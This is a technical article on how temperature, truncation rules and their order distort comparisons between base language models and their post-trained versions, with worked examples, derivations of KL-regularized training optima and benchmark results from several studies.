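# How decoding and sampling settings distort comparisons between base and post-trained language models

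## From next-token probabilities to text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one token from those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text until some rule ends the output. This procedure is called decoding, and *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bridge between a next-token predictor and a text generator. Anyone who compares two models has to choose the decoding settings.

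The choice of sampling settings can decide the result of a comparison. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, tested Meta's Llama-3-70B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the version that Meta trained further to follow instructions, on questions from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The prompt held five worked examples, and both models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The weights and the exam stayed the same while the sampling settings changed. At a common default setting (temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, both explained below), the original model scored 78.0 and the tuned one 78.5. At temperature 1.0 with no tokens excluded, they scored 63.5 and 75.9. The further training therefore appears to add half a point at the first setting and about 12 points at the second. The error margins run from about 2 to 5 points, so the half-point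 gap is indistinguishable from zero, while the 12-point gap is hard to attribute to noise.

### How a setting picks a token

Suppose the text so far is "The train was late." and only four tokens can follow: "We", "It", "Then" and the end token, a special token by which a model ends its text or its turn in a conversation. (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens.) The model gives each token a raw score, its logit. Let the logits be 2.30, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

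$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the four exponentials are about 10, 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 20, so the probabilities are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%.

Temperature changes the ratios between token probabilities, since $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Halving the temperature squares every ratio, so "We" leads "It" by 10 to 6 at $T = 1$ and by 100 to 36 at $T = 0.5$. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of every ratio, which flattens the distribution. The ranking of the tokens never changes. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature goes to 0, always picks the top-ranked token, so in the example it writes "We" every time, just as it would if "We" had a probability of 99%.

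Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) points out that even absurd continuations keep some probability, so sampling from the full distribution will occasionally pick one. Truncation rules remove these unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2, "We" gets 62.5% and "It" 37.5%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as nucleus sampling. With p = 0.9, "We" and "It" reach only 80%, so "Then" is also kept, which brings the total to 95%. The end token is removed, so the text cannot end at this step.

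The settings also interact, because a typical implementation applies the temperature first and then truncates the resulting distribution. At $T = 0.5$, "We" and "It" together have 93% of the probability, so the same p = 0.9 now removes "Then" too.

| Setting | "We" | "It" | "Then" | End token | Entropy (nats) | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no truncation | 50.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 1.14 | 3.1 |
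| T = 0.5 | 68.5% | 24.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 0.81 | 2.2 |
| T = 2 | 37.9% | 29.4% | 20.8% | 12.0% | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Greedy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| T = 1, top-k with k = 2 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 0 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| T = 0.5, top-p with p = 0.9 | 73.5% | 26.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 1.8 |

The entropy column measures how uncertain the next token is, in nats: $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. Its exponential is the effective number of options, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the number of faces on a fair die. The untruncated example is about as uncertain as a die with 3.1 faces. On news text, Shi and colleagues found an average entropy of 2.37 nats per token for Llama-2-7B and 0.52 for its chat version, or roughly 10.7 and 1.7 effective options. A rule that trims unlikely tokens therefore has far less to trim in the chat version.

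These steps repeat at every position. Suppose a text can begin with A (60%), which then splits evenly into two continuations, or with B (40%), which has only one. The most probable complete text begins with B, at 40% against 30% for each of the others. Greedy decoding never produces the B text because it picks A at the first step. Temperature 0.5, applied token by token, lowers the B text's probability to 31%, whereas squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would raise it to 47%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how models choose "random" numbers, therefore recomputes the softmax at every position for each temperature instead of rescaling the probability of the finished answer.

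A model that has written "1" may be finished or may go on to write "17", so the probability of the answer "1" has to include the probability that the end token comes next. Otherwise it also counts cases where the model continues to "17", and the probabilities of the two answers are not comparable. In practice, a length limit often ends the text before the model produces an end token. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages with GPT-2 and ended each one at an end-of-document token or at 200 tokens, whichever came first.

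### Base models and post-training

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of its training text, which can include more than raw web pages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of more selective material, then on long documents. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the selective material. A recent base model may therefore have trained on a good deal of text in question-and-answer form, so "base" describes the training objective more than the data.

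Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Preference training comes next in many recipes, and its most common form in open models is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes DPO as teaching the model to prefer the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the well-rewarded ones more probable. When the reward is "verifiable", a program scores the answers, for instance by checking a mathematical result or running code against tests. The order of the stages and the names for the resulting models vary between developers. Papers call them instruct, chat or aligned models, and the terms "post-trained" and "tuned" cover them all.

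### When a setting is a confound

Write $M(\text{model}, s)$ for a model's score at decoding setting $s$. The measured effect of post-training is then the gap

$$G(s) = M(\text{tuned}, s) - M(\text{base}, s).$$

A setting confounds this comparison if changing it changes $G$ while both models' weights stay the same. In the MMLU case, switching from the default setting to plain sampling lowered the base model's score by 14.5 points and the tuned model's by 2.6, so the gap grew by 11.9 points. If both scores had dropped by the same amount, the gap would not have changed.

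A statistician might prefer to call this an interaction, because the size of the training effect depends on the setting that both models share. "Confound" describes the mistake people make in practice, which is to measure at one setting and attribute the whole difference to training. Using the same settings for both models does not remove the problem. Both MMLU comparisons did this, and their results differ by a factor of about 25.

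It helps to distinguish claims about the probabilities a model assigns for a given prompt, before any decoding rule is applied, from claims about the text it produces under a particular decoding setting. Counting sampled answers mixes the two, because the model, the decoder or both can make the counts lopsided.

Ansari separated the effect of the model from that of the sampling settings by asking models for a random integer between 1 and 30 and computing the probability of every possible answer, without sampling. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform. The distance is the share of probability that would have to move to other integers to make the distribution uniform. For Google's gemma-3-4b, it rose from 0.135 in the base model to 0.966 in the tuned one, which put almost all of its probability on 17. Adding top-p 0.95 at temperature 1.0 changed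 the distances by a median of only 0.035. So for this task, the unevenness comes from the models' own probabilities, and one common truncation setting adds little to it.

Under greedy decoding, the same two models each return one fixed answer. Their outputs look equally deterministic, even though the base model's most likely integer has a probability of 6% among its valid answers and the tuned model's has nearly 100%. "This model always gives the same number" would be true of both models' greedy output but badly wrong about the base model's distribution.

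Exact probabilities still depend on the prompt, and base and tuned models rarely get the same one. A base model continues a pattern, while a tuned model is trained to reply within conversation markup and may open with a pleasantry before the number. Ansari gave the base models a prompt with two solved examples that ended in "A:" and started the tuned models' reply with "Answer: ", so both had to give the number at the same point. If the tuned models' replies had not been started for them, the comparison would have mixed the effect of post-training with the effect of forcing the answer's position.

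Claims about output are useful in their own right. A company that will run Llama-3-70B at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 needs to know the figures 78.0 and 78.5, and has little use for the full distribution. It is a mistake, though, to report a claim about output as a claim about the distribution, or the reverse.

### Why researchers compare pairs

Researchers usually compare a base model with its tuned version to find out what post-training does. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style for answering. Any test of this hypothesis needs measurements from the base model as well as the tuned one. Laubrock, for example, tests a version of it by comparing what a model represents internally with what it answers, before and after post-training.

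Models available only through a company's interface do not come with a base version to compare against. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which studies whether post-training makes models invent more references, explains that the effect of post-training on closed models cannot be separated from other differences between them. A difference between two vendors' products could come from data, size or architecture as easily as from post-training. The study therefore uses three open model families, each with four checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), one for the base model and one after each later stage of training.

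Comparing a base model only with its final tuned version removes most of those alternatives but treats post-training as a single step. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on another open model family, instead follows its models through four stages, so the difference between neighbouring checkpoints isolates the effect of one stage. In the 70-billion-parameter model, RL cut the average response on three chat benchmarks from 367 tokens to 253, and the DPO stage that followed raised it to 495. Comparing only the start and end points would have shown the overall increase but not the earlier drop.

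Such releases are still uncommon. Yang and colleagues note that most developers, including Meta with Llama 3, publish no intermediate checkpoints, and that many training recipes now interleave the stages. Studies therefore keep using the same few open model families. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how models cooperate, takes its 21 main checkpoints from seven of these families, using one base, one SFT and one further-trained version of each. It is not yet known how far findings from these mostly small models apply to the largest commercial ones.

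Ai2 released more for Olmo 3 than most developers do for their models, publishing the checkpoints, training data and code. In its release post, *Olmo 3*, it argued that sharing only the end result hides what others need to study or adapt a model. Ai2 trained several kinds of model from the same base model. "Think" models write out their reasoning before answering and "Instruct" models answer directly; both go through SFT, DPO and RL. "RL-Zero" models go straight from the base model to RL. In December 2025 Ai2 added a 32-billion-parameter Think model, made by running the same RL stage for another 21 days, which lets researchers compare shorter and longer runs of the same kind of training.

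In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints to trace where outputs become more alike. They point out that the Instruct SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not the base model. The step from base to Instruct SFT therefore includes two rounds of fine-tuning, and a reader who assumed the Think and Instruct routes were parallel would attribute the effects of both rounds to Instruct SFT alone.

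Even a perfect set of checkpoints controls only for differences in training, not decoding. Karouzos and colleagues ran all 13 models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 to keep the comparison controlled, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0.

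## How post-training concentrates the distribution

Post-training usually lowers the entropy of a model's output, which researchers call entropy collapse. The four-token example above gave the entropy at one position, but a response has hundreds. Yang and colleagues summarise a whole response with the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens per position, averaged across the response.

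### Measuring the branching factor

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree in which every choice of token is a fork. If responses are $N$ tokens long and their total entropy is $H$, the effective number of complete responses is $e^H$. The branching factor $B$ is the number of branches that a perfectly even tree would need at each fork to end in that many leaves:

$$B^N = e^{H}, \quad \text{so} \quad B = e^{H/N}.$$

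Trees of different shapes can have the same $B$. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one model has two equally likely options at each of two positions, while another has four at the first position and only one at the second. Both can produce four equally likely texts, so both have a branching factor of 2, but in the second model the first token determines the rest of the text.

Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. For short responses, they computed the entropy at every position. For long ones, they used the average negative log-probability of the sampled tokens, which takes less compute and converges to the average entropy as the text gets longer. They averaged over the 50 responses, took the exponential, and then averaged over the prompts of a task.

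The measured branching factors are lower bounds because a limited sample misses rare branches. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the simplest sampling estimate of entropy kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64. Branching factors also depend on how finely a tokenizer splits words. A base model and its tuned version share a tokenizer, so the ratio between their branching factors is more reliable than either number alone.

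Decoding settings affect the measurement too. Under top-p 0.9, a position where one token has 90% of the probability or more counts as having a single option, whatever uncertainty remains in the other 10%. Temperature matters more. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, Yang and colleagues got 1.31 for Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its tuned version. Someone who measured only there would conclude that tuning had barely changed the distribution. (Part of the closeness probably comes from the task, since a worked exam answer leaves less open than a story does.)

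### How large the fall is, and where in the text

At temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9, the base models' branching factors were typically 2 to 5 times those of the tuned models. The largest drops, from about 12 to about 1.2, were at the first positions of a response. A text would have a branching factor of about 1.2 if one position in four had two equally likely options and the rest had only one. Across the Llama models, tuning affected the branching factor more than model size, model generation or prompt detail did. Tuning reduced it least in OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3.

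For these ratios, Yang and colleagues put the tuned models' prompts in the official chat templates, the fixed markup that presents a prompt as a conversation, but gave the base models none. The gap therefore includes the effects of both the new weights and the template, and some of the fall at the first positions may come from the template.

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, which has no meaning to narrow the possible continuations. Yang and colleagues suspected that a model becomes more predictable simply by conditioning on its own growing output. To test this, they replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with the same number of random tokens and had the same model continue from there. The branching factor jumped where the random tokens ended and then generally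 fell again, in both kinds of model. One tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 throughout, too narrow a range to show a clear curve.

The experiment shows that the branching factor declines over a response with or without tuning, and that tuning lowers its level and makes the early decline steeper. An average over the response mixes these two effects, so a model that writes longer responses can have a lower average branching factor because of length alone. To rule this out for models trained to reason at length, Yang and colleagues cut all responses to the same length. The reasoning models still had lower branching factors than ordinary tuned models of the same size at every length tested.

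### Which training stage causes it

Results differ on whether SFT or DPO narrows the distribution more. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model by 42.3% and DPO lowered it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Yang and colleagues also measured checkpoints from RLHFlow, an open project that publishes complete training pipelines. There SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it only slightly more, to 2.17. PPO, an RL algorithm applied to the same SFT model, also ended at 2.17. In nats per token, this is a drop from 1.40 to 0.85 and then to 0.77, so SFT accounts for almost nine-tenths of the total. A variant that repeats DPO on the model's own fresh outputs avoided part of this drop.

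Measures that compare finished texts add to the disagreement. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) scored how much poems written to the same prompt differ in meaning, using Tulu 3, a family of checkpoints trained from Llama-3.1-70B. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so each stage roughly halved it. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that found SFT preserves diversity and DPO reduces it.

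The effect of SFT probably varies with the demonstrations, because the model learns to imitate them and its entropy should move toward theirs. A narrow set written in one house style will lower entropy a lot, but a varied set may not. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this reading, since it found that whether a fine-tuned model was less or more diverse than its target depended on the model and the dataset. The size of the SFT effect in one model family is therefore weak evidence about its size in another.

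### Steering a base model with a few words

Tuning could lower entropy by reshaping the whole distribution, or mostly by changing how a response begins. If a base model's response starts with "Sure, here are the steps:", the rest may already be fairly predictable. Yang and colleagues favour the second explanation and tested it with a procedure called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word before the base model continued.

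Most of the nudges came early in the response. After them, the base model's branching factor dropped quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly, but still considerably, on MMLU. The small model's role was to steer the large one, since the large one was more capable.

The result shows that a base model already contains low-entropy continuations that a few words can reach. It is weaker evidence that these words work through style, because the small model supplied whatever word it would have written, which could be a polite opening or the first step of the solution. Some of the fall in entropy may also be built into the procedure, which intervenes where the base model is uncertain. The timing is better evidence, because the base model needed much less help after a few early words.

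Zhang and colleagues asked tuned models for several responses, each with a probability, instead of a single response. With this prompt, which they call verbalized sampling, Tulu 3's poems kept a diversity score of around 30% through the later training stages, about two-thirds of the base model's score. So a tuned model that gives nearly the same poem for every direct request can still produce a fair range of poems when prompted this way. Entropy and branching factor describe a model's responses to one kind of prompt, so a low value does not prove that training erased the alternatives.

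### Why preference training can act like a lower temperature

Steering explains how a response can become predictable after its opening, but leaves open why training favours some responses so strongly in the first place. Part of the answer follows from the objective itself. RL and preference training commonly aim for a high reward while penalising the model for moving away from a reference model, its starting point. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model being trained gives to a complete response $y$, and $r(y)$ for the reward. Training then maximises

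$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

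where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for $r(y)$ and putting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. DPO targets the same optimum without training a separate reward model.

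GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what this optimum looks like by comparing two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1) - r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

Small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$. A model trained perfectly on that objective would give nearly all of its probability to the responses with the highest reward. This concentration of output on one or a few responses is called mode collapse, and here it is the optimal solution.

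With verifiable rewards, every right answer usually gets the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and the ratio between two right answers' probabilities stays the same as in the reference model. If one correct solution was 15 times as probable as another before training, it is still 15 times as probable at the optimum. Entropy can still fall, because the wrong answers lose probability. GX-Chen and colleagues count the remaining imbalance between right answers as collapse too, since by their standard a diverse model gives a high probability to every good answer. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants variety, but the imbalance here comes from the reference model, and training only fails to correct it.

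*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the reward term and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it. The two accounts are compatible. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective favors variety, because a model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all the correct answers.

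To make a model sharper among equally good responses, the reward has to contain something more. Zhang and colleagues propose that it contains typicality bias, a preference among human raters for familiar, fluent text. They use a response's log-probability under the base model as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

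with the base model as the reference. Substituting this into the optimum turns the extra term into a power:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Among responses of equal true quality, the last factor is constant, so the tuned distribution over them is the base distribution raised to the power $\gamma = 1 + \alpha/\beta$ and rescaled. This is equivalent to applying a temperature of $1/\gamma$ to whole responses. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, that temperature is 0.5.

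The same formula explains a remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. They give good responses a reward bonus that grows as the reference probability shrinks, which amounts to setting $\alpha = -\beta$. The exponent becomes zero, so the optimum gives all good responses the same probability.

Zhang and colleagues found evidence for a positive $\alpha$ in 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness score. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. In four other preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of those datasets uses ratings from GPT-4, so the pattern extends beyond human raters. However, responses with the same correctness score can still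 differ in clarity or completeness, and a clearer response may well be more probable under a base model. The estimates of $\alpha$ could therefore partly reflect a preference for better writing rather than for familiar text.

The estimates also cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted $\alpha$ to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, the whole-response coefficient would be 200 times smaller, or about 0.003. The exponent would then be about 1.03 with $\beta = 0.1$, which is hardly any sharpening, but nearly 4 with $\beta = 0.001$. The data therefore support the direction of the effect but barely constrain its size. A direct test would plot the tuned model's log-probabilities against the base model's for responses of equal quality, where the formula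 predicts a straight line with slope $\gamma$.

The derivation also differs from real training in two ways. First, preference training usually starts from an SFT checkpoint and uses it as the reference. The optimum then contains the SFT distribution multiplied by the base distribution to the power $\alpha/\beta$, which is not a pure power of either. Second, SFT uses no reward, so typicality bias in preference ratings cannot explain the fall from 4.05 to 2.35 in the RLHFlow checkpoints. It can explain at most the part that preference training adds.

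### Sharpening whole responses and sharpening tokens

The power in the formula acts on complete responses, while a decoder's temperature acts on one token at a time. Their effects differ much more if, in the earlier example with A at 60% and B at 40%, A has ten equally likely endings instead of two. Each response starting with A then has a probability of 0.06, and the single response starting with B still has 0.4.

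At a token temperature of 0.5, B's share is 31%, as before. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses instead gives each A text a weight of 0.0036, or 0.036 for all ten together. The B text gets a weight of 0.16, which is 82% of the total.

| Distribution | All A texts | Each A text | B text | Effective number of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 6.0% | 40% | 7.8 |
| Token temperature 0.5 | 69% | 6.9% | 31% | 9.1 |
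| Whole responses squared | 18% | 1.8% | 82% | 2.5 |

Here the lower token temperature makes the output slightly more varied, because it shifts probability toward A, the token with many endings. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses cuts the effective number of responses by two-thirds. It also reverses the ranking of the first tokens, which no token temperature can do. If post-training had sharpened this model by squaring whole-response probabilities, greedy decoding would start with A in the base model and B in the tuned one. A researcher who lowered the base model's temperature to imitate the tuned model would make the two less alike.

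Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove the general point. For a power $\gamma$, the two methods weight a candidate next token $x$ as follows, where the sums run over everything that could follow it:

$$\text{whole responses: } \sum_{\text{futures}} p(x, \text{future})^{\gamma} \qquad \text{token temperature: } \Big(\sum_{\text{futures}} p(x, \text{future})\Big)^{\gamma}$$

Sampling from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole sequence to a power, favours a token with a few very probable continuations. In low-temperature sampling, a token's weight depends only on the total probability of its continuations, so many less probable continuations can count as much as one very probable one. Karan and Du argue that this difference matters for reasoning, where a wrong step can look plausible and still have no single highly probable continuation.

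Sampling exactly from the sharpened distribution would require a sum over all possible responses, so the program approximates it with a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples when only the ratios of probabilities are known. It writes a block of text with the base model, picks a random earlier position, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the rewrite based on each version's probability under the base model, correcting for how likely each version was to be proposed. After ten such attempts, it moves on to the next block. With $\gamma = 4$, this used almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

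They tested this power sampling with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. A version trained with GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, on problems from the same collection solved 78.5%. RL therefore appears to add 28.9 points over ordinary sampling, but lowering the temperature gains 19.4 of those points and power sampling gains 25.2, without changing the weights. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the RL training, the original model solved 57.3% with power sampling, while the RL version solved 53.7%.

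When Karan and Du scored all the MATH500 responses by their probability under the base model, the RL model's responses clustered tightly at the most probable end, while the power samples were more spread out. RL therefore had not simply produced the power distribution, although samplers with different distributions can reach similar accuracy.

The gains also do not carry over to every model and test. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested the method with Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, power sampling solved 13.75%, compared with 9.58% for sampling at temperature 0.6 and 13.33% for greedy decoding, a gain of about one problem over ordinary sampling and almost none over greedy decoding. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it matched ordinary sampling at 10.00%, slightly below greedy decoding. The share of responses without a final answer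 rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A base model can assign high probability to repetitive text, and sharpening the distribution over whole responses then favours repetition as well as good reasoning.

Computation time is becoming less of an obstacle to using the method as a baseline. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution and runs 7 to 40 times faster than the Metropolis–Hastings version, with comparable accuracy. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by rewriting text mainly around uncertain positions. They report that the power distribution differs from the base distribution mostly at a small number of clustered, high-entropy decision points, much like the choice between A and B, and hardly at all in the predictable text between them.

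## Temperature and truncation on flat and peaked distributions

A tuned model's next-token distribution is usually more peaked than its base model's, so the same temperature or top-p value affects the two models differently. Suppose the base model gives four candidate tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and the tuned model gives them 0.97, 0.02, 0.007 and 0.003. The base model then has 3.6 effective options and the tuned model has 1.17. For simplicity, suppose these distributions apply at every position, although real text mixes positions where several tokens are plausible with positions where one is nearly certain. This makes it easy to see how small effects per token add up over a response.

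### Why a moderate temperature makes a tuned model look deterministic

A temperature of 0.5 squares the ratios between token probabilities. The ratio of the top token's probability to the second's rises from 4:3 to 16:9 in the base model and from 48.5:1 to about 2,350:1 in the tuned model. The base model still produces all four tokens regularly, while the tuned model produces anything but its top token only about once in 2,000 tokens.

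| Temperature | Base: top token | Base: effective options | Tuned: top token | Tuned: effective options | Tuned: 100-token samples identical to the most likely text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40.0% | 3.6 | 97.0% | 1.17 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 46.0% | 3.3 | 99.5% | 1.04 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 2.9 | 99.95% | 1.004 | 95% |

The last column is the probability of picking the top token 100 times in a row. For the tuned model at $T = 1$, this is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. For the base model, it is below $10^{-27}$ at all three temperatures. Ten samples from the tuned model at $T = 0.5$ would be identical 61% of the time, and a researcher who saw this might conclude that post-training had left the model with a single response. At $T = 1$, the same model would rarely write the same text twice.

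The ratio between the two models' effective options falls only from 3.1 at $T = 1$ to 2.9 at $T = 0.5$. A comparison based on this per-token ratio would look stable across temperatures, even though the tuned model's finished texts go from almost all different to almost all the same.

### How a small tail derails a base model

The example so far contains only sensible tokens, but a real model also gives a little probability to thousands of bad ones. Suppose the base model spreads 2% of its probability at each step evenly over a tail of 1,000 tokens that would derail the text, such as a word from an unrelated topic or a fragment of code. The four sensible tokens share the other 98% in the same proportions as before. The chance of avoiding the tail for 200 tokens is $0.98^{200}$, or 1.8%, so 98% of samples of that length contain at least one derailing token. If the tuned model's tail also has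 1,000 tokens but only 0.01% of the probability, 2% of its samples contain one.

| Temperature | Base: 200-token samples with a derailing token | Tuned: 200-token samples with a derailing token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 7% | under 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 2% |
| 1.3 | over 99.9% | 54% |

Temperature has a strong effect here because each tail token is thousands of times less probable than the top token, and raising such a large ratio to the power $1/T$ changes it greatly. With these numbers, the base model looks broken at $T = 1$ and mostly fine at 0.7. The tuned model fails in the same way at a higher temperature, so the measured gap between the models is largest at temperatures where the base model has failed and the tuned one has not.

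The tail sizes are invented, and the calculation assumes that every tail token derails the sample, although models often recover from an odd word. Longer samples are also more likely to contain a derailing token. At $T = 1$, the share of the tuned model's samples that contain one rises from 2% to almost 10% when the samples are 1,000 tokens long.

### What truncation removes from each model

At $T = 1$, top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps the base model's four sensible tokens and drops the entire tail, because the three most probable tokens have only 88.2% of the probability and the fourth takes the total past 90%. Rescaling restores the original probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10%. The share of derailed samples falls from 98% to zero.

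In the tuned model, the top token alone exceeds 90%, so top-p 0.9 removes every other token. With $p = 0.98$, it would keep the second token too. Removing the other tokens, which hold only 3% of the probability, would seldom change the answer to an exam question, but it makes every sample the same text. On this peaked distribution, top-p 0.9 at $T = 1$ narrows the output more than $T = 0.5$ does without truncation. A researcher who applied top-p 0.9 to both models would improve the base model's text but make the tuned model deterministic.

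Top-p protects the base model less at high temperatures. At $T = 1.3$, the tail grows from 2% to 15% of the probability, which leaves the four sensible tokens with 85%. To reach 90%, top-p has to keep about 350 of the 1,000 tail tokens, and the sampler still picks one of them about 6% of the time. Applying top-p before the temperature would remove the whole tail.

The order in which temperature and truncation are applied can change a model's accuracy. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. At temperature 1.3, the model scored 16.0% when top-p 0.95 was applied after temperature and 37.5% when it was applied before. At temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, the order changed accuracy by at most 4 points in the seven models of the main test. The popular program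 llama.cpp truncates first by default, while other programs apply temperature first, so two laboratories can report the same settings but sample from different distributions.

Other truncation rules handle the enlarged tail differently. Top-k with k = 40 keeps only 36 of the tail tokens in the example, so the tail makes up less than 1% of the picks. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. At 5%, it removes the whole tail in the example. In La Rosa's test at temperature 1.3, with the temperature applied first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 7.0% without truncation, 16.0% with top-p, 26.8% with top-k and 39.5% with min-p. This order matches the example. But La Rosa does not rank the rules, and the best one varied between models.

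### The MMLU test

Yang and colleagues measured these effects in real models with the MMLU test described at the start. They ran five models at temperatures 0.6 and 1.0, with and without top-p 0.9 truncation at each temperature, and averaged accuracy on 200 questions over 64 trials. Between the strictest and loosest of these four settings, the base model Llama-3-70B lost 18.6% of its score and Llama-3-70B-Instruct lost 3.3%. As the example suggests, the base model in this pair was much more exposed to unlikely tokens.

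Yang and colleagues overstate their results when they put the tuned models' losses below 10% and describe such models as insensitive to decoding. In their own data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 19.8% of its score, slightly more than the much larger base model. These two models differ in size as well as training, and an 8-billion-parameter base model might have lost even more. But knowing that a model is tuned is clearly not enough to predict how much its accuracy depends on the settings.

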